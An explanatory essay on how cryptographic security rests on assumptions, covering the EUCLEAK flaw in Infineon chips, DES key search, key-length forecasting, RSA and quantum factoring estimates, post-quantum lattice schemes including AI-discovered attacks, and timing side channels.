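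He estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years and had gone undetected in about 80 evaluations at VAN.4 or VAN.5. These evaluations were not independent, because Infineon had submitted related products with the same kind of library and evaluators could reuse earlier results. One version of the chip received five certificates between 2012 and 2020. If the evaluations had been independent, each with the same chance of finding the flaw, 80 misses would put that chance below about 4 per cent, by the same reasoning as for reactor vessels.

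Again, the points scale would have given the right answer. No official rating has been published, but a rough count gives 13 to 16 points for identification and 9 to 12 for exploitation, for a total of 22 to 28. The scope was also right, since the certificates covered the cryptographic library and Slegers lists "Crypto does not leak" among the promises of such a certificate.

The list even included the general type of attack, but evaluators did not apply the list correctly. The vulnerable step was an old method, the extended Euclidean algorithm, and Roche found no earlier side-channel attack on its ordinary form. He quotes an academic paper that describes it as safe, to the best of its writers' knowledge, because nobody had published such an attack. This claim of "no known method" rested on few recorded attempts.

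Roche noticed that the calculation time varied between signatures, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation. Evaluators may have noticed this too and thought the 32-bit disguise was enough. Roche gave up in summer 2023 and returned to the problem in early 2024. The project took two years, with long breaks, whereas ENISA expects testing a new chip for VAN.5 to take about three person-months.

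He could not choose or see the YubiKey's private keys, so he practised on a cheap programmable card with a similar Infineon chip. ENISA now calls such a card a "sibling product" and requires the manufacturer to consider whether attackers could use one in place of an open sample.

By July 2024 Infineon had told Roche that it had a working fix, which made the disguise much larger. But most chips already in use cannot receive a new library. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners could not update their existing devices. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a set of conference slides, lists corrected libraries for all the affected chip families except the oldest, as well as new Common Criteria certificates.

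Attacking one person's device is still difficult. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* points out that the attacker needs physical access, specialised equipment and detailed knowledge of the account. Roche advises owners to keep using an affected device rather than go without one. But others can now work from his description, and Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024.

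### How far to trust the points

The scores are less exact than they look. Using a machine that costs €201,000 can add four more points to an attack's score over the two phases than using one that costs €199,000. Spending two years inventing an attack adds at most 6 points, only one more than spending five weeks. The points also don't measure the harm an attack can do. ROCA and EUCLEAK have similar totals, but ROCA worked remotely on any vulnerable public key, while EUCLEAK required somebody to open each device.

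Defenders of the scale can reply that it is meant to help different laboratories reach consistent decisions. Evaluators have to justify each number, the manufacturer can challenge it, and the certification body settles disagreements. Without a scale, they would still have to judge whether an attack was too hard, and it would be less clear why they disagreed. In both Infineon cases, even a fairly careless count of the points would have given the right result once someone knew about the attack.

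A second objection is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many cards may lose customers. The usual reply is that laboratories need official authorisation and that the certification body, which has less to gain from a pass, makes the final decision. These safeguards protect well against a laboratory giving an attack a generous score in its report. They do less to make the laboratory look hard for attacks, because the certification body cannot check the score of an attack that nobody tried.

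Evaluators may also treat public knowledge as harder to obtain than it is. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued that the real world was two steps ahead of the Common Criteria. He pointed out that, under the general evaluation method, evaluators at the two lowest levels were not expected to know about particular conference papers or detailed university research, both of which attackers could read.

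That exemption did not cover smart cards at VAN.5, where evaluators have to consider recent attacks. The smart-card rules still treat building an attack from a new paper as work for an expert, which earns 5 points for identification. This is reasonable while the attack takes real skill to reproduce. Once somebody releases a tool with clear instructions, a proficient attacker can do it, which earns only 2 points, and evaluators who haven't noticed the tool will rate the card too highly.

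## DES and key lengths set by extrapolating computing power

Evaluators scoring an attack on a smart card have to judge the attacker's skill, equipment and time. If the best attack on a cipher is to try every key, cryptographers only have to estimate how many keys the attacker can try. Computing power has grown steadily enough for people to forecast that number decades ahead.

The attacker in such a brute-force search needs an encrypted message and a piece of the original text, such as the standard opening of a bank transfer. He tries one key after another until one decrypts the message to match that text. On average he tries half of the 2^n possible n-bit keys. Each added bit doubles the work, so ten added bits multiply it by 1,024. He can also split the search among machines, so doubling the hardware halves the search time.

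### Fifty-six bits

In 1975 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) published a draft of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM cipher for protecting the government's unclassified data. It became a federal standard in 1977, and businesses adopted it widely. Its key has 56 bits, which gives about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. IBM said it had spent 17 person-years on analysis without finding an attack faster than trying every key.

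Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University thought the key was too short even if attackers had no faster method than trying every key. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977), they estimated the cost of a machine to do this. A million chips, each testing a key every microsecond, would try them all in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. The machine would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 for each key it found. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years, and recommended keys of 128 to 256 bits.

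Diffie had already presented the design at an NBS workshop in August 1976. As Meissner (1976) records in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, engineers objected that existing chips would take at least 40 microseconds per key, and that a million special chips would cost closer to $100 each than $10. They made their own list of possible machines. A modified supercomputer could be ready by 1978 but would take 23 to 91 years to try every key. A million-chip machine costing $72 million could do it in a day, but would not be ready until 1990 and had only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working.

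NBS said in its summary that nobody could have a one-day machine running before 1990. It did not mention another machine on the list, which would take three months, cost $13.5 million and be ready by 1982, with a 60 per cent chance of success.

At a second workshop a month later, one participant estimated that a machine able to find a key in one day would cost $200 million and said that nobody would ever build it. According to *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), the participants concluded that 56 bits were adequate for business "at present" and that anyone who needed more security could encrypt twice.

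The highest estimate was ten times Diffie and Hellman's, a difference that only four more key bits would have covered. But in 1976, adding bits could have delayed the hardware. Engineers from Collins Radio, which was building DES equipment, said the cipher was already close to the most they could fit on one chip and that a more complex one might have to wait another two years.

The more serious mistake was underestimating how long people would use DES. Even if NBS was right that a one-day machine would not be possible until 1990, that gave the standard only 13 years, and people were still using it after 20. In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) predicted that they would keep using it because they had invested so much in DES equipment.

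### The 1998 machine

*Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) contains a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In 1997 volunteers found a DES key in about four months by sharing the search over the internet.

US officials still maintained that companies and foreign governments could not decrypt DES messages, or would need months and multimillion-dollar computer networks to decrypt just one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine to refute them, as it explains in EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998). The machine cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build.

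On 15 July 1998 EFF's machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. *DES Key Search Project*, a page about the design, gives the machine's speed as 92 billion keys a second. At that rate it had tried about a quarter of the possible keys, fewer than the half needed on average. Trying them all would have taken nine days, which agrees with the average of 4.5 days in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998).

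The same article calls the earlier predictions of falling costs "dead-on", which overstates the accuracy of some of them. Diffie recalls that in about 1981 Robert Jueneman forecast that by 1995 a $10 million machine would find a DES key in two seconds. In 1995, a group that included Diffie and Wiener estimated that it would take six minutes, 180 times as long.

### Attackers by budget

That estimate comes from *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues, 1996), which works out what attackers with different budgets could do. At the time, US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys, and two French students had just broken one in a few days with idle computers at their school. The table gives the paper's average search times.

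| Attacker | Budget | Tool | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | almost nothing | spare computer time | 1 week | infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | programmable chips | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
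| Big company | $10 million | custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

EFF's machine took much longer than the three hours given in the table, although it cost nearly as much as the table's budget. Most of EFF's money went on research and design, whereas Blaze and colleagues mainly counted the cost of chips bought in quantity.

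The last row shows how Blaze and colleagues chose 75 bits. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than DES, so an agency that could break DES in 12 seconds would need 12 × 2¹⁹ seconds, or about 73 days, and would spend about $19 million per key. Blaze and colleagues wanted data to stay secret for 20 years, and assumed that the computing power available for a given cost would double every 18 months. This added about 14 bits, and they recommended at least 90.

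### The Lenstra–Verheul formula

Lenstra and Verheul turned this reasoning into a general formula in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, first published in 2000. They started from a date when people considered a known key length acceptable. DES came out in 1977 and was due for review every five years, so they assumed its 56 bits were adequate for commercial use until 1982.

They then assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every 10 years, roughly in line with US national output. Each doubling lets an attacker try twice as many keys, and one more bit cancels it out. For a cipher as fast as DES to be adequate until year y, the key needs

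56 + (y − 1982) × 12/18 + (y − 1982)/10 bits.

For 2026, this is 56 + 44 × 12/18 + 44/10 = 56 + 29.3 + 4.4 = 89.7, or 90 bits after rounding up.

"Adequate" here means adequate for a business. By Lenstra and Verheul's figures, a machine that could find a 90-bit key in a day would cost about $840 million in 2026, which a large state could afford. They also did not claim that DES had been safe from governments in 1982. They repeat a story that somebody offered Wiener a five-year-old machine like his own at 85 per cent of the price.

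Users who disagree with the starting date can change it. Someone who thinks DES was adequate until 1995 needs only 80 bits in 2026. Users can also change the two growth rates, and the next table shows how this affects the key length needed in 2026.

| Computing power per dollar doubles every | Budgets double every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 109 bits | 105 | 103 |
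| 18 months | 95 | 90 | 88 |
| 24 months | 87 | 83 | 81 |

The computing rate matters much more than the budget rate. But all of these figures are well below 128 bits, the shortest key length in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES. Finding a 128-bit key takes 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times as much work as finding a 90-bit key. Even the fastest growth in the table leaves a margin of 19 bits, or a factor of about half a million.

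The computers that run Bitcoin repeatedly calculate a hash function, and *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) puts their combined speed in 2020 at about 2⁶⁶ hashes a second. If that much hardware could test keys at the same rate, it would take an average of 97 days to find a 90-bit key and about 73 billion years to find a 128-bit key.

### Why the forecast has held up

Lenstra and Verheul tested their growth rate for computing power against designs for machines that find DES keys. They started from a 1980 estimate that a $50 million machine would take two days to find a key, and calculated that a $1 million machine in 1993 would take about six hours. Wiener's design would take 3.5 hours. The method was less accurate for 1998. It predicted 4.6 hours for a machine with EFF's hardware budget of $130,000, but EFF's machine took an average of 112 hours. One explanation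 they give is that a small project gets less computing power for each dollar.

A later machine, COPACOBANA, fell even further short of the trend. Smart and Thomé say that it cost about $10,000 in 2006 and took 6.4 days to break a DES key, when the same trend predicts about an hour and a half. Its programmable chips are enough to explain the difference, since Blaze and colleagues had estimated that such chips cost about 130 times as much per key as custom chips. In any case, an error of a factor of 100 corresponds to less than seven bits of key length, and here the error overstated the attacker's strength.

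Anyone could check the forecast by measuring how fast a chip tests keys and looking up its price. Computing power also grew steadily. In a 2004 handbook chapter, *Key Lengths*, Lenstra suggests that the 18-month doubling known as Moore's law may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers plan their improvements around it. He points out that no similar mechanism controls how quickly people find better attacks.

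A cautious user could also easily add a large margin, because by 1996 encrypting with a 128-bit key took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. By contrast, TEPCO would have had to move generators and switchgear to protect Fukushima Daiichi from a higher flood. AES keys are at least 128 bits long, so few AES users need to know whether the minimum adequate length for 2026 is 83 or 105 bits.

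### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody finds a better attack than trying every key. Lenstra and Verheul expected users to replace a cipher if someone found a better attack on it. Blaze and colleagues made the same assumption, but warned that cryptographers regard it as "rash" and that many of them would use keys at least twice as long.

Forecasts of computing power cannot predict new methods of attack, such as the one that weakened the hash function SHA-1. By the reasoning used for key lengths, a hash needs twice as many bits as a key, so the 160-bit SHA-1 should have been adequate until 2013. In 2005, a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a theoretical attack that needed fewer steps than brute force. By 2020, better methods and more computing power let others produce a collision (two inputs with the same hash) of a kind particularly useful to attackers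 for less than $100,000.

Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, is a better attack in theory. It would find a 128-bit key in about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, but the steps have to run one after another, and using four times as many machines only halves the time. At a million steps a second, one quantum computer would need about 460,000 years, and a million of them would still need 460. Riedinger calculated in 2026 that energy limits do not rule out this search, but Smart and Thomé call breaking a 128-bit AES key infeasible even with a quantum computer.

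The formula also covers only attacks on a single key. Suppose an attacker has recorded a million messages that begin with the same known text, each encrypted under a different key. He can encrypt that text with a trial key and compare the result with all million messages at once. He will find one of the keys about a million times sooner, as if each were 20 bits shorter, although he can't choose which one he finds.

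An attacker can also do some of the work in advance. Smart and Thomé cite an estimate from around 2006 that, after a week's preparation on a $12,000 device, a $12 chip could find any DES key in half an hour.

Finally, the year in the formula has to be the year when the secret stops mattering. An attacker can store an encrypted message and wait for better computers, and re-encrypting the original with a longer key doesn't protect the stored copy. Medical records encrypted in 2026 that must stay secret for 30 years need 113 bits. If the system stays in use for 20 years and its last records must stay secret for another 30, the relevant year is 2076 and the formula gives just over 128 bits. Lenstra thought it would "stretch the imagination" to use such a model beyond about 2050, so the exact figure means little. Anyone with such records can use AES with a 256-bit key.

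## Public-key encryption and the assumption that no fast attack exists

Two computers need to share a secret key before they can use AES. A shop and a customer who have never met can agree on one with public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The two keys are mathematically related, so an attacker can try to calculate the private key from the public one instead of guessing it. The encryption is secure only while nobody knows a fast way to do that.

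### Why RSA rests on an assumption

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA system at MIT in 1977. The owner of a key multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product N and a number e. The owner also keeps a private number d, for which ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message m, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by N and sends the remainder, c. The owner raises c to the power d, divides by N and gets m back as the remainder.

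If p = 3 and q = 11, then N = 33. If e = 3, then d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4.

Anyone can factor 33 and work out d. But N usually has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and no publicly known method would let ordinary computers factor a well-chosen number of that size in a useful time. RSA's users assume that no such method exists, and that nobody can decrypt a message without factoring N. Nobody has proved either assumption. Checking a factorisation takes only one multiplication, so a proof that factoring is hard would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, which is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly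 can also be solved quickly. Without a proof, the evidence that RSA is secure is a long record of failed attempts to factor large numbers quickly.

### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in his Scientific American column. He printed a message that the inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit N, later known as RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day.

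Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994. Around 600 volunteers had shared the work over the internet for about eight months. The message was "the magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

Faster computers explain little of the difference. At the growth rate that Lenstra and Verheul later used for key lengths, a dollar would buy about 2,600 times as much computing after 17 years. That increase alone would have reduced 40 quadrillion years to about 15 trillion.

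The amount of work gives a rough way to separate the two causes. The volunteers used about 5,000 "MIPS-years", the work that a machine doing a million instructions a second would do in 5,000 years. Suppose that Rivest's estimate was for one machine of that speed:

- The volunteers' computers together were about 7,500 times as fast, because they did 5,000 years of its work in eight months.
- The factoring took about 8 trillion times less work than the estimate implied.

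If Rivest had a faster machine in mind, the second factor is larger still.

Much of that second factor was available almost immediately. The inventors' 1978 paper used a method by Richard Schroeppel that needs about e^√(ln N × ln ln N) operations. For RSA-129 this is about 6 × 10¹⁷, or some 19,000 years at a million operations a second. The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, and needed roughly a quarter of that. So the 40 quadrillion years came mostly from assuming a slow method, and better hardware did very little to correct it.

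The 1978 RSA paper recommended using numbers of 200 digits, which it estimated would take 3.8 billion years to factor. Researchers factored one in 2005 with a newer method. RSA's users have responded to such advances by using longer keys, which works as long as each new method still becomes much slower as the numbers grow.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

In 1994, the year that RSA-129 fell, Peter Shor published a method for which longer keys are little help. It needs a quantum computer, but the arithmetic is simple enough to follow with N = 33:

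1. Choose a number that has no factor in common with N, such as 5.
2. Divide its successive powers by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 10.
3. Take the remainder halfway through the period, 23, and look at the numbers on either side of it. The first, 22, shares the factor 11 with 33, and the second, 24, shares the factor 3.

Some starting numbers fail, and the attacker then tries another. Ordinary computers have no known fast way to find the period when N has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so doubling the length makes the attack take only about eight times as long. A version of the algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA, but not symmetric ciphers such as AES.

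No quantum computer is large enough to do this to a real key. Qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, make errors so often that engineers must spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Researchers therefore express the difficulty of breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key as a number of physical qubits:

| Year of estimate | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|
| 2012 | about 1 billion |
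| 2019 | 20 million |
| May 2025 | under 1 million |
| February 2026 | under 100,000, on different hardware assumptions |

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains that the 2019 estimate kept the earlier assumptions about the hardware and was lower because of better algorithms, error correction and circuit layouts.

Craig Gidney of Google reached the 2025 figure, again without assuming better qubits. He did this mainly by calculating the powers approximately instead of exactly, with a method that three French researchers had published in 2024. Their version saved qubits but took 1,000 times as many operations as earlier methods, and Google reduced this to twice as many. A second layer of error correction also let Gidney store idle logical qubits three times as densely. The calculation would take up to a week, compared with about eight hours for the 2019 design.

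The lowest figure in the table is for Pinnacle, a design from the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum. It uses more compact error-correcting codes, but The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer* notes that these codes need connections between distant qubits, which nobody has demonstrated at that scale. The machine would also have to diagnose errors faster than the older codes require. Iceberg has tested the design only in simulation.

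In March 2026 Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million, for a different type of machine. An attacker could do half the calculation in advance and finish it about nine minutes after seeing a particular public key. Google withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that lets others check the resource estimate without learning the method.

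When Gidney's estimate came out, Google said existing machines with suitable error rates had about 100 to 1,000 qubits. Building one a hundred or a thousand times larger, and keeping it running for days, may take a long time. But someone who relied in 2012 on the difficulty of building a billion qubits overestimated how many an attacker would need by a factor of 1,000, or 10,000 if Pinnacle works. Gidney doesn't see how to reduce the number by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware, and Iceberg changed them.

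### Replacements that fell to ordinary computers

The US standards agency NIST began looking for quantum-resistant replacements in 2016. Two late-round candidates failed in 2022, and neither attack needed a quantum computer. As *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts, Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Other researchers broke SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, by using extra information that the scheme requires the two parties to exchange.

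Rainbow had been public since 2005, and the method behind SIKE since 2011. More than a decade of study is a respectable record, but relatively few people had worked on either problem. A contest for quantum-resistant schemes also naturally draws attention to quantum attacks.

NIST's main choices use a different problem, learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair 3 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The owner picks two public coefficients, say 2 and 7, and works out 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. She then adds a small random error and publishes 8. An attacker sees many such equations, each slightly wrong. He could solve exact equations with school algebra, but combining inexact ones magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. The smallest version of ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on keys, has 512 secret numbers.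 Cryptographers call this lattice cryptography because the attacker's task amounts to finding a particular point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

According to *TAPAS* (2025), the reason for trusting the problem is that nobody knows a fast classical or quantum method for solving it under suitable conditions. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed to have found a fast quantum method for some versions, but two other researchers found a bug in it and Chen withdrew the claim on 18 April. The security writer Bruce Schneier had said that the original claim did not surprise him, and he thought that lattice systems had not had nearly enough analysis for anyone to be confident in them (*New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, 2024).

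### A faster attack that is slower in practice

Full-size random lattices need large keys. To save space, ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA build their equations from blocks in which each row of 256 numbers is a shifted copy of the one above, with some signs changed. These "structured" lattices are also faster to use, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does this. Its unreleased Claude models had found the method. Two weeks earlier the company had sent drafts to the US government and to outside cryptographers, some of whom formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of blocks of size n, the running time grows as n^O(log n), far more slowly than the exponential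 time of earlier attacks.

Slower growth wins only when n is large enough. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an old attack needs 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one needs n^(10 log₂ n):

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁷⁷ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2²⁴⁵⁸ | 2¹⁶⁹⁰ |

The new attack is better than the old one at the larger key size, although neither is anywhere near feasible there. It has no realistic chance of working at the key size people use. Mathematicians call this kind of gain an asymptotic improvement.

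ML-KEM and ML-DSA also never approach the sizes at which the new attack is faster. Their stronger versions keep n at 256 and use more blocks, which makes Anthropic's algorithm much slower. CIRG described the number of operations it needs as "galactic", a word computer scientists use for algorithms that are faster only on impossibly large problems. Attacking even the smallest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. By contrast, Gidney's attack on a 2,048-bit RSA key needs about 6.5 billion of the most demanding basic operations, or fewer than 2³³.

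Anthropic said it had tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical threat. According to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), the company still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Lower confidence is reasonable even though nobody can use the result, because cryptographers previously had no evidence that the pattern helped an attacker this much, and the qubit estimates for RSA show how far an attack can improve after it is first published. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make any difference at real key sizes.

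A few months earlier, Claude had found a more direct attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. Anthropic disclosed the attack in July 2026, and ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST then dropped HAWK. However, three of the four papers from November strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, and Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on those.

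### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's algorithm from recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use "OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis". It does not cite a paper for these attacks or give the key sizes at which they would help.

The exponential time hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The solver must decide whether any assignment satisfies the whole list. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every such puzzle in 2^(εn) steps. Hundreds of papers have used this hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard too.

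OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its internal models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. By the company's account, reported in Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and Lean, a program for checking proofs, verified it a day later. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the bound in the Lean version is slightly weaker than the manuscript's but still enough to refute the hypothesis. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim.

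Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent examination, but wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that their verdict was still pending on 7 November. Specialists writing that month used different wording. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic that "claim to refute" the hypothesis, while Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

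The improvement is tiny. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. With a million variables, it is only about 3 per cent less than n, even before allowing for the unknown constant in front. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

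Researchers can also fall back on a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose one from 1990 that excludes only algorithms running in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, and show that many of the old results still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. A cipher designer has no such fallback if someone breaks the cipher at the particular key size where it has to be secure.

### Discoveries without names

Two days after Anthropic's publication, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the companies or the systems.

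Some readers connected the two events, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's work. The agencies referred to more than one company, and the NSA's accompanying guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The NSA did tell operators of national security systems to remove several widely used methods, but it had never approved those methods for such systems and did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

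Before the announcement, rumours claimed that an AI lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA, but Anthropic's papers report no such break. What the agencies know about other systems remains secret. Keeping a working attack secret is sensible, but it makes outsiders' failure to find one weaker evidence of security than it looks. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. This would help outsiders judge how strong the evidence from each failed attack is.

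### Preparing for the limit to fail

Attackers can also store messages encrypted with RSA and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt them. If a hospital stops using RSA in 2036, a machine built in 2050 could still expose older records that must stay secret for 30 years. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* notes that earlier switches to new cryptography took 10 to 20 years.

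Governments have therefore set deadlines without waiting for a suitable machine:

| Date | US requirement |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive federal civilian systems must use quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves, so users continue at their own risk |
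| End of 2031 | The same federal systems must use quantum-resistant signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows the old methods |

Signatures get an extra year because nobody can use a future quantum computer to forge one in the past. But Google warns against delaying the change too long, since signature keys last longer and manufacturers sometimes build them into hardware. Google and the internet company Cloudflare both aim to finish their changes by 2029. All these dates assume that nobody will have a large enough quantum computer before then.

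A hybrid key exchange avoids relying on a single assumption. Two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then hash both together to make their AES key. An attacker has to break both methods to recover the key. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 64 bytes of messages for a common elliptic-curve exchange and 2,272 for the middle version of ML-KEM, so including the old method adds less than 3 per cent to the message size.

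A hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve scheme protects users if someone finds a fast attack on ML-KEM for ordinary computers, as happened to SIKE, but not if someone finds a quantum attack on ML-KEM and builds the machine to run it, because that machine would also break the elliptic curve. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids with different mathematical foundations and wants NIST to standardise more of them. NIST has already chosen HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

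Engineers can also build systems that let them replace the algorithms, a property called crypto-agility. An organisation has to know where it uses each algorithm and be able to install another without rebuilding the rest of the system. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler, quoted in MeriTalk, would judge readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change. Devices such as the YubiKeys with Infineon's faulty library fail that test because their owners could not update them.

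Agility also brings a risk, because an attacker may be able to force a system that accepts several algorithms to use the weakest. Nor does it protect messages that someone has already recorded. To protect those, senders have to follow CIRG's advice before sending them and choose the highest security level that the application can support.

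## Side channels and faults: attacks the security model left out

Longer keys and hybrid schemes protect a message from an attacker who has to solve a mathematical problem to read it. An attacker who can time the computer, measure its power use or make it miscalculate may get the key without solving the problem. This can happen even when the scheme has a correct security proof, because the proof covers only what the attacker can see and do in its model.

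### What a security proof covers

Cryptographers usually define security with a game. *OAEP Reconsidered* (Shoup, 2001) describes the standard one for public-key encryption. The attacker has the public key and can ask for the decryption of any ciphertexts he likes. He then chooses two messages of equal length, and a referee encrypts one at random and gives him the result. He can ask for more decryptions, though not of that ciphertext, before he guesses which message was encrypted. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better.

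The proof gives a recipe, like Rogaway's for forged signatures, for turning any attacker who wins the game into a program that solves a problem people believe to be hard. If the problem is hard, nobody can win. But the attacker in the game can only submit ciphertexts and receive messages. He can't measure time or power use, and the computer never makes a mistake. A real attacker who measures how long a decryption takes is doing something the game doesn't allow, so his success does not contradict the theorem.

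### Timing

To decrypt with RSA, a computer raises a number to the secret power d. A simple program goes through the bits of d one by one, squaring a running result at every step and doing an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. The extra multiplication takes time, and how much depends on the numbers involved.

Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that an attacker can use the total time to find the whole key, not just roughly how many of its bits are 1. The attacker records the input and total time for many operations, guesses the next bit, calculates how long that step would have taken for each input, and subtracts this from the totals. The remaining times vary less if the guess is right, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation, and more if it is wrong, because the subtracted numbers are unrelated.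 If a hundred steps each add one unit of variance, a right guess reduces the total variance from 100 to 99 and a wrong one raises it to about 101.

Kocher tested this on a 120-megahertz PC running a common cryptographic toolkit. Each operation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of less than 0.06 per cent of the mean. With 250 measurements per trial, the right guess left less variation than a wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials. That 88 per cent success rate is for a single step, not a whole key. But after a wrong guess the later steps show no meaningful pattern, so an attacker can detect the mistake and go back.

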